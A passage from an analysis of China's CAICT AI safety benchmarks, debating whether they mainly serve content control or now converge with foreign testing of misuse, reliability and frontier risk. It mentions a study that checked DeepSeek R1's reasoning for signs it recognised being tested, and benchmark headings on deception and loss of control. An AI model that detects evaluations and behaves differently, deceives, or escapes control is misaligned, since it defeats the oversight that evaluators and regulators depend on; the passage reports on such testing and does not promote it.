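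A more sceptical interpretation is that CAICT is doing content control under newer names. The best evidence comes from CAICT itself, which acknowledged in a November 2025 report that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's work on DeepSeek's R1 is a good example. Fan and colleagues had checked R1's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group also examined R1's reasoning, but reported that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk.

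This explains much of the 2024 benchmark but fits the later tests less well. A model that writes working malware is dangerous under any government, and so is a phone agent that carries out a criminal's instructions. Hallucination isn't a political concern either. CAICT has clearly moved beyond censorship into misuse and reliability, and the case for convergence is strong in those areas. Supporters of convergence can also cite the headings for deception and loss of control in version 2.0, but sceptics can reply that CAICT has published no results under them.

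The balance could shift quickly. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet, reported from the July 2026 World AI Conference that concern had begun to move from harmful content to autonomous agents. In September Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had raised the risk of loss of control. If the regulator asks for evidence on loss of control, CAICT already has a benchmark that can include it and an alliance whose members are used to submitting their models.
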